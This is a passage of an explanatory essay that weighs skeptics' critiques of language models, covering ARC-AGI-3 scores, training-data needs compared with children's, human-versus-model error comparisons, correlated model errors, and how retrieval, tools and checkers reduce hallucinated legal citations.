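According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, a system beats the benchmark when it matches human efficiency on games it sees for the first time. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra beats it with the adapter. ARC Prize found that the model's predecessor already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised "how efficiently it learns" in a comment included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

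These results refute some strong claims. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) cited the "persistent difficulty" of ARC tasks for large neural models to support its view that the architecture itself is indifferent to systematic structure. Reasoning models had already solved most of ARC-AGI-1 by then, and six months later one had nearly perfect results on the games.

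But a system can beat the benchmark without being intelligent by the 2019 definition. The game score counts experience only from the first move, so it leaves out everything a model learned in training. For a language model, that includes far more text than a person has read, and possibly thousands of similar games. ARC Prize tries to rank only systems that nobody prepared specially for the test, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Astra learns the game in front of it as efficiently as people do. The next section discusses whether it is as efficient overall.

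### The methods they had asked for

Some skeptics think the results vindicate them. Chollet's 2019 paper recommended program synthesis, in which a system solves a task by writing a program for it, and many later approaches to ARC have used it. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize to a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python. In *Schema* (2026), an agent also works out each game as a program.

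Marcus had campaigned for symbolic models for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds such models of the games. He also considered Astra a real advance.

Marcus has a point that reliable reasoning needs explicit structure. Astra's notes on one game recorded the position of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms in a compact code, much as a programmer might. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a trained network wrote those symbols as text. If so, the network learned to use them, and nobody had to combine it with a separate symbolic system of the kind Marcus had in mind. That would count against the idea that learning from data couldn't supply the structure. Marcus himself complains that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works, so neither he nor his opponents can be sure whose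 view Astra supports.

Marcus's claim could also become impossible to refute if any use of symbols counted as support, because a model that solves a hard problem will nearly always write something with symbols in it. Evidence for his claim would have to show that systems with built-in symbolic parts beat equally large ones without them, and the ARC record contains no such comparison.

### A test that keeps changing

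ARC has needed a new version each time models mastered the old one, and critics could conclude that no version measured what it was supposed to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that Chollet's approach may tie AGI so closely to one class of puzzle that the approach measures aptitude for those puzzles.

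The foundation's answer is that it always expected to change the benchmark. It says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". That is a reasonable way to find out what current systems lack. It also means that a very low score at launch is partly the result of design, as with Humanity's Last Exam, and a poor basis for predicting how long the weakness will last. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months.

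Chollet's position has changed less than the benchmark scores. In 2019 he wanted research to aim at broad, human-like abilities. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits o1 and o3 with the first signs of "fluid intelligence" in language models. It also says that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers, and that highly efficient adaptation is still "well outside our reach". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

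Astra's results count against that assessment but don't quite contradict it. The games were new, but each one shows exactly when the player has finished a level, which is the kind of feedback that reasoning models need, according to the paper. Most work doesn't provide such feedback, and Marcus expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks for that reason.

Early reports about GPT-6.2 Astra fit his expectation. TecStudio relays complaints that the model stopped in the middle of long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops, and thezvi writes that it has great difficulty working out "what did the user want me to do". These are anecdotes about a new product, and other users liked it. They still count against taking 100% on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general ability, because the games were built partly to test whether a player can work out an unstated goal. The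 model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

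## Do models still need far more data than people?

GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In 2018, Marcus listed deep learning's need for large amounts of data first among his ten concerns.

### A word learned from one definition

Marcus wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". He illustrated how people learn this way with the made-up word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. Anyone who reads this definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, and can work out that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus credited this to the human ability to represent abstract relationships between variables, as algebra does. He also cited his own experiment,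 in which seven-month-old infants learned an abstract rule from two minutes of examples.

Today's chat models can learn a new word from a definition in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt defines "schmister" and asks whether a 45-year-old woman whose only sister is 43 has one, they answer no. The model's weights don't change. The definition has an effect only while it is part of the text the network is processing, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the product has saved a note.

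Training changes the weights, so what a model learns that way lasts, but one sentence among trillions of words usually has little effect. People can learn a word from a single definition and remember it. A child who hears the definition on Monday may still know the word on Friday. Marcus's complaint therefore still applies to training, though no longer to learning from a prompt.

In-context learning, which lets a model learn "schmister" from one sentence, itself takes a lot of training. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, notes that it seems to appear only in models with very large amounts of training data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite earlier research showing that induction heads, parts of a network that in-context learning requires, develop only after a model has processed 2.5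 to 5 billion tokens.

### How many words does a child hear?

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month. In homes with little talk, the figure may be only 100,000. His upper estimate also includes two or three books a week for older children. The code for his graph, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (mcfrank, 2024), amounts to these formulas for the total by a given age:

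upper estimate = 12 million × age + 13 million × (age − 5), from age 5  
lower estimate = 1.2 million × age

By age 13, a person has encountered between about 16 million and 260 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses a figure of 100 million and says that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token averages three quarters of a word, that is about 11 trillion words.

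| Estimate for a 13-year-old | Words | Llama 3's words for each of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 16 million | about 720,000 |
| Middle | 100 million | about 110,000 |
| Upper, with heavy reading | 260 million | about 43,000 |

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but its own figures imply a factor of more than 100,000. Frank's range of 1,000 to 100,000 is for older models, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 500 billion tokens.

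### What can a model learn from 100 million words?

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Its main track allows at most 100 million words, and a smaller one at most 10 million. The organisers provide a collection of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories, conversations and Simple English Wikipedia, but entrants can use other text. Since 2025 they have also limited how many times a model may train on the same text, usually to ten, because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

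Many of the tests compare probabilities. BLiMP, a grammar test, pairs sentences like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports these scores, in percent, for the organisers' GPT-2 baseline and for SubSegDeBERTa, a model that learns during training how to split words into fragments. Both learned from 100 million words.

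| Test | What the model has to get right | Chance | GPT-2 | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| COMPS | Whether one made-up thing inherits another's properties | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Entity Tracking | What is in each box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learned a good deal of grammar but little else that these tests can detect. Of the four tests, COMPS is the closest to the schmister example, because a model has to reason about words it has never seen. Neither model scores much above chance on it. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK and Entity Tracking as noisier than the other two, so small differences on them mean little.

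Progress in the competition has been slow. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The organisers used it as a baseline in 2025, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the main track, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry narrowly beat it, by 58.3 to 57.3. The most popular idea was to order the training text like a school curriculum, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network or the training task worked better.

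The 2026 BabyLM round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The round's entries brought no large improvement in the main track. The model in *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) scored 76.6% on BLiMP, while three versions of GPT-BERT scored between 74.6% and 79.3%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported the main track's highest EWoK score at the time, only 59.5%.

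### Is the comparison with children fair?

Llama 3 learned much more from its 11 trillion words, including law, chemistry and several programming languages, than a child learns from 100 million. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to match a child at a particular skill.

For basic grammar, the data gap between models and people nearly disappears. Charpentier and colleagues report that some BabyLM models did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But these models trained on the same text up to ten times, so a gap of up to tenfold remains if repeated text counts as extra data.

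For learning from a definition, the gap is much smaller than 110,000-fold, but it remains. Induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times a child's 100 million words. This is a minimum, because induction heads alone don't enable a model to reason about schmisters. When the BabyLM organisers tried to replace some of their tests with prompts in 2025, they found that models trained on so little text couldn't do in-context learning reliably. Choshen and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

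Children also see and touch things. If a camera recorded what a child sees for 12 hours a day until age 13, at one megabyte per second, the video would take up about 200 terabytes, compared with about 60 for Llama 3's text at four bytes per token. But most of the video would be repetitive and contain little information about language, and children born blind also learn to talk. Sight probably explains more of the gap in knowledge about objects than of the gap in language.

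Adding images to the training data hasn't yet made models data-efficient, either. No entry in BabyLM's former image track beat the organisers' baselines, though Charpentier and colleagues think the track's design may be part of the reason. EgoBabyVLM, a newer benchmark, uses about a thousand hours of video from cameras worn by babies and young children. Leading models did worse than expected on this messy footage, according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*.

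Evolution may also explain some of the difference. Frank mentions the theory that infants start with core knowledge of objects, people and events. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. A hundred million words take up about 600 megabytes at six characters each. Counting the whole genome as extra text would cut the ratio only from 110,000 to about 50,000. But this probably understates what evolution contributed, because a short set of instructions may be enough to describe a better-designed learner that needs much less data.

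How much built-in knowledge children need is disputed. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes a model that learned the meanings of words from minimal data without preprogrammed assumptions. The model learned to recognise simple things such as balls, far less than a two-year-old can do.

Frank's other explanation is that adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say. Simple speech alone doesn't seem to explain much. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia as training text in English, French and German, and found no consistent advantage for grammar. Feedback has had limited success too, since no entry in BabyLM's track for learning from a teacher model beat the best models in the main track. According to research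 summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, children's advantage comes from how they learn rather than how much input they receive.

These corrections help explain the gap, but not all of them close it. An engineer who has only text still has to make up for whatever evolution and the senses give a child. And, as Frank points out, adults pass most of the tests that researchers give language models after encountering far less language.

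### Getting more out of the same text

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly, so some of the gap may come from inefficient training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how well a model can do with limited text but unlimited computing power in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They used 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, which is within the range a person encounters by age 13.

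The usual remedies are to reread the text and to enlarge the network. Both eventually made predictions worse, because the models overfitted, meaning that they learned details of the training text that don't help with new text. Kim and colleagues countered this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text, then fell steadily with size:

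loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss is about 3.47, so even an infinitely large network would improve it by only 0.04.

Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the loss of 3.43 that the formula predicts for a single, infinitely large network. One theory is that each network learns different features of the text. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match all the methods combined. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method got better results from 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did from 73 billion.

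The factor of 5.17 comes from extrapolating fitted curves to infinitely many networks of unlimited size, so nobody can achieve all of it. The method is still practical, because one small network trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. But even a full fivefold reduction in data would only lower the ratio from 110,000 to about 21,000.

Other researchers have found that when data is scarce, models trained to fill in randomly hidden words predict new text better than ordinary language models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds random hiding to ordinary next-word training, which takes more computing power but improves the results from a fixed amount of text.

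### "Dramatically worse than people"

Some prominent AI researchers now say much the same as Marcus. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates the conversation to 25 November 2025.

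Sutskever's example was a model that fixes one bug and introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. CTech reports that he blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, for making models too narrowly focused. He also blamed companies for choosing training tasks with benchmarks in mind. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at that but little else.

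His judgement is worth taking seriously because he helped build such models, but he supported it with an example and an analogy rather than a measurement. His company also stands to gain if the field needs new ideas more than bigger models. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 ten months later are evidence against a broad version of his claim, though they are little evidence of how much training a model needs first.

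Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, who co-wrote Lake and colleagues' 2016 paper, made a similar criticism in 2026. DonanımHaber reports that he thinks models capture patterns in data well but don't develop common sense, social understanding or physical reasoning the way a baby does.

### When would a shortage hold progress back?

So far, data inefficiency seems to have made progress more expensive without stopping it. Models have improved a great deal, although Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows only 3% a year. The inefficiency has probably held models back on subjects with little text, such as obscure papers and artworks, which they still invent details about.

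The computing power that developers spend on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, according to the same paper. A common rule for using it efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. The computing power required is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a fourfold increase means twice the parameters and twice the text. If demand for text doubles every year and supply grows by 3%, a developer that already uses a share s of all suitable text will run short after

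ln(1/s) / ln(2/1.03) years.

That is about one year if s is 50%, and three and a half years if it is 10%. Using a fifth as much data would add about two and a half years. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't calculate a date. Sutskever thinks good pretraining text is already running out.

A shortage of text needn't stop progress, because developers can use their computing power in other ways. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model can practise on mathematics or programming problems while a verifier checks its answers, which requires little new human writing. Sutskever said, based on Twitter posts, that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

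A shortage of expert examples is harder to avoid in fields where no program can check the answers. Suppose a medical specialty has 500 experts who can each spare 100 hours a year, and one good example takes five hours to write and check. They can produce 10,000 examples a year. If a model needs 1,000 examples, the experts can supply them in about five weeks, but if it needs 100,000, they will take ten years. In such a field, the need for data limits progress once each further improvement takes more examples than the experts can supply.

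Putting examples in the prompt could help, since models can learn from far fewer examples there than in training. A million-token prompt has room for a textbook and many worked cases. But these don't permanently change the model, so it has to process them again, or load the saved results, for each new conversation.

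## Do people make the same errors?

People learn from far less data than language models do, but they still make many mistakes. Defenders of the models sometimes answer the skeptics by arguing that an error can't show a fundamental defect in the models if people make it too.

### What the argument needs

Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. People make this error.
2. People nevertheless have the ability in question, such as reasoning or understanding.
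3. Therefore a system can make the error and still have the ability.

People who have an ability can make the same error as a model, so the error alone doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. It also doesn't show that the model has the ability, because the same error can have different causes. A person who copies 1111 as 1110 has slipped and will probably copy the next odd number correctly, whereas Marcus's networks got every odd number wrong. To show that a model's error is like a person's, a defender needs evidence that the model and people make it under the same conditions and on the same questions.

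An error that people and models share can also be a serious defect in both. A calculator would be of little use if it made as many mistakes in long division as its owner.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They expect things to fall but lack the motor control to hold on to them.

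A fair test therefore has to separate missing knowledge from other obstacles. The obvious way is to give people and machines the same instructions, time and practice. Firestone also suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or using different materials for each. For example, when people try to recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, their accuracy suddenly collapses once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy collapses in the same way when researchers pick the pieces to suit networks. It had declined gradually on pieces picked to suit people, which looked like a basic difference in how people and networks see.

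Preparation made a similar difference in a test of nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the boy who the teachers know feeds bark", where each verb must be matched to its noun. People had done better than language models in an earlier comparison, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind then added a few worked examples to the models' prompts. With these examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

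Fair tests can also confirm that people and networks differ. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All of them scored at or near chance. He found no superficial obstacle that would explain the failure, since the task had only two possible answers and ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples.

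A defender can abuse the distinction by blaming any failure on some undiscovered obstacle. That explanation deserves weight only if removing the obstacle improves the result, as it did in Lampinen's test. The distinction also matters less to users, who depend on a model's performance whatever its competence.

### Remembering words that weren't there

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had people study lists of 12 words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". All the words on a list were related to one that was missing, in this case "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time.

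Researchers have since given language models similar tests, asking whether particular words were on the lists. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models and took its human figure from an earlier study that used the same lists. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested GPT-4.1. The table shows how often models and people wrongly said that a word had been on a list.

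| | Related missing word | Other missing words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 0% | 0% |

Cao and colleagues regard GPT-4.1's result as consistent with the human effect, but the model makes the error far less often than people do, and the larger open models hardly make it at all. The smallest Qwen model has a different problem, because it accepts about a third of all missing words, whether or not they are related.

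The comparison is unfair to people, though, because the word lists stay in the text the model is processing, so it can in effect look back at them. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tested a system without that advantage. It used a network that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, and counted a word as remembered if it was similar enough to the studied words. With a cut-off strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the system accepted 58% of the related words that weren't on the lists, compared with about 55% for people in the studies the paper cites. This suggests that the error comes from keeping the gist of a list instead of the list itself. If so, the error may be a better analogy for facts that a model half-remembers from training than for text in its prompt.

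### Belief and logic

The evidence for a shared error is stronger in reasoning. People accept some invalid arguments far more readily than others because they already believe the conclusions. For example, they are more likely to accept "All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays" than "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors," although both have the same invalid form. In one early experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

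*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and five language models, including GPT-3.5, on newly written problems of this kind. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer.

They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. The participants had to pick exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six, and as a group they did not do significantly better than that. The models generally did better than the people. Realistic rules, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, helped people and three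 of the models. The benefit for the other two models was only marginally significant.

Even among arguments of the same type, people and models tended to get the same ones wrong. The defenders' argument depends on this kind of evidence. It also weakens the inference that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew from GSM-Symbolic, because people's accuracy also changes when a problem's content changes but its logic doesn't. However, the models tested predate reasoning models, so the results don't show how strong the bias is in current models.

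Irrelevant details, which caused the largest losses in GSM-Symbolic, distract people too. In a standard test of attention, people see a row of letters such as BBCBB and have to respond only to the middle one. They slow down when the outer letters call for a different response, but still get 93% to 96% right. The six open models that de Langis and colleagues tested scored only about 40% to 60%, when guessing would give 50%. People and models share this difficulty, but the models make far more errors, some of which may have come from trouble finding the middle letter.

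### Altered pictures

Small changes to a picture can also mislead people. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who looked for changes that would fool several networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. To make the networks call a cat a dog, the changes had to add doglike features. People who saw the altered picture only briefly also called it a dog.

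Another experiment used patterns of noise that look meaningless to people but that networks label with high confidence as objects such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from labels available to the network, they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. They chose "crossword puzzle" because it was the best label available, not because they thought they were looking at one. The network had no "none of these" option either.

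Both results suggest that networks and people respond to some of the same patterns, but they don't show that people are as easy to fool. Elsayed and colleagues searched for changes that the human eye wouldn't filter out, while the standard attacks on RobustBench fool networks with changes that people hardly notice. Firestone adds that people may ignore some changes only because their eyes can't detect them or their screens can't display them. Even if that explains the difference, people would still be harder to fool than networks.

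### What equal scores hide

A person and a model can get the same score while making very different errors. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families of questions. A careful person who made occasional random slips could pass as many families, but rechecking the answers would catch most of her mistakes and few of Astra's.

It also matters whether a model is less confident when it makes an error. In another of Cao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 studied pairs of invented objects and locations, then had to tell them from false pairs that recombined the same names. It accepted 17% of the false pairs when each name had appeared in only one studied pair, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. People's memory also gets worse as more facts share the same names. The model's probabilities were somewhat useful as a warning, because in the harder condition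 it rated the false pairs, on average, about as likely to have been studied as not. But the probabilities varied widely. If they were spread evenly around that average, the model gave about a quarter of the false pairs odds of at least 80 to 1 of having been studied, so it would have made nearly half of its mistakes with high confidence.

People also often learn from their errors. De Langis and colleagues used a card-sorting test in which the rule changes several times and the player must work out the new one from feedback. Adults typically need about two attempts to find it and get 70% to 80% of cards right overall. The six models they tested got 27% to 44% right and didn't improve with more feedback on the same rule.

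De Langis and colleagues didn't let the models write out their reasoning, because people have to answer in about a second. That makes the test fairer but limits what it shows about current products. Astra, which can reason at length, learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people. But a model may repeat a corrected mistake in its next conversation unless its developer retrains it. One advantage of retraining over teaching a person is that a successful repair reaches every copy of the model at once.

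### Five reviewers or one reviewer five times

Errors that coincide are harder to catch. Suppose five people review each document and the majority decides. Each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If the five always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just as one reviewer would be. Partial overlap in their errors also makes the majority less reliable. If all five are wrong together on 5% of documents, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring its total to 10%, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time.

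Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions both models got wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
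| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more with each other. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing five weak models with five strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

Some of this agreement may not reflect a weakness specific to models. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, or if the answer key is wrong, people would agree on the same "wrong" answer too. Kim, Garg and colleagues did not test people on the questions, but they cite a study of creative tasks which found that different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did.

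They also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable rather than misjudged. But if the firms' models make the same mistakes, an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm has less chance of an interview at another.

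### How good are the human figures?

Many comparisons between models and people rely on poor measurements of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines often came from small samples or convenience samples, that people and models sometimes answered different sets of questions, and that reports left out the uncertainty in the human score.

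Even a large sample measures particular people under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on Chollet's grid puzzles, describes its averages as the typical performance of a paid internet worker "at the given pay rate". Paying more for correct answers, or allowing less time, could have changed the result.

Researchers sometimes borrow a human score from an older experiment. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychological experiments for AI agents, is unusually open about where its human baselines come from. For one level of its scoring, it calculates 24 of the 31 baselines from the original participants' data and sets two others without measuring anyone. Three more, for recognising pictures, come from a study whose photographs were probably harder than *CogArena*'s pictures, so these baselines make the agents look better than they should.

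Recent papers propose better ways to compare people with models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the models, and testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use.

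### Choosing the right comparison

Which people researchers should test depends on the claim. ARC and Humanity's First Exam were meant to show that their tasks are easy for people. That claim needs evidence that ordinary people can do the tasks, because one expert's success shows only that a task is possible. The exact average score matters less. If models then fail after comparable preparation, the failure supports a skeptic's diagnosis.

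A hospital deciding whether a model should read its scans needs to compare the model with the radiologists who read them now, with their usual equipment and time. Besides average accuracy, the hospital needs to know which scans each gets wrong, how serious the errors are and whether a second reader would catch them. If the model and the radiologists miss different scans, using both may work better than using either alone, even if their error rates are identical.

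People who can reason are still sometimes swayed by a believable conclusion, so the same error in a model does not show that it cannot reason. But human error is a poor answer to a patient whose scan the model misread. It is also inaccurate to call a model "human-level" when it has only beaten the average of some internet workers, unless those workers would otherwise do the work in question.

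## How much do retrieval, tools and checking make up for?

Developers have given language models help similar to what people use to reduce their own errors. A system can retrieve documents before it answers, hand a calculation to ordinary software, or test an answer before anyone uses it. This help doesn't change the network's weights, so the product can make fewer errors even if the model still has the same weakness.

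### Looking things up first

Retrieval usually works in four steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search, often by converting it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the documents that match most closely and picks out the relevant passages.
3. It adds these passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages together.

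Retrieval helps most with rare facts, which models tend to invent, and with events after the end of training. If the date of an obscure court case is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have learned it. But the search still has to find the right document, and the model has to read it correctly.

Legal research companies adopted retrieval early, and one promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three retrieval-based tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. LexisNexis's tool was the most accurate, at 65% of answers. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate and was accurate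 42% of the time. The company's other tool hallucinated much less but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

Some errors came from relying on documents that no longer applied. The LexisNexis tool answered a question about abortion law with a legal standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Text about the old standard closely resembles the question, and a search based on similarity can't detect that it is out of date. In another error, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Passages that only seem relevant can also make an answer worse, much as Jia and Liang's added sentences did.

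Those were products of 2024, and newer evidence is patchy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) warns that legal tools with retrieval still hallucinate, but its figures come from the published version of the same study. On HalluHard's difficult questions, the best system with web search failed to support nearly a third of its claims. Vectara's summarising test measures only the reading step. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Vectara's July 2026 error rates as 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The article confuses two Google models elsewhere, so these second-hand figures need some caution. If they are right, models would still make some errors even with a perfect search engine.

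### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. The June and December 2025 counts come from *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025), the June 2026 count from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the latest from Vaquill AI (2026).

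| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are from the United States. The database grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, but it grew at a steady rate between December and October.

These numbers don't measure how often models invent citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The count could also rise because more lawyers were using chatbots, even if the models were improving, and some of the lawyers may have used a chatbot without retrieval.

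The cases show that a quick check doesn't help if nobody runs it. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, and UNC Law Library mentions a court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Scientific papers have the same problem. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a Columbia University study that found fabricated references in one in 277 papers indexed in the medical database PubMed in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

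### Handing work to software

A model with tools can write a request in an agreed format, such as a sum or a short program. The software around the model runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The arithmetic is then as reliable as any other computer arithmetic. Tools also help with long mechanical procedures, so models that failed to list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle could write a program that printed them.

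Tools can remove errors in carrying out a calculation, but the model still decides what to calculate and can misunderstand the question. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a model that wrongly subtracts the five small ones would get the wrong total even with a calculator. A calculator also can't correct a model that has miscounted the mugs in a picture.

### Why the best checks are cheap and exact

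Suppose a model's answer is right with probability q, and a checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of accepted answers that are right is

q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and the checker makes no mistakes, every accepted answer is right, and the model needs ten attempts on average to produce one. If the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, only 68% of the accepted answers are right. A model that usually fails therefore needs an almost perfect checker. The check also has to be quick, because most of the answers it examines will be wrong. If each check takes an expert a day, one right answer takes two working weeks of the expert's time on average.

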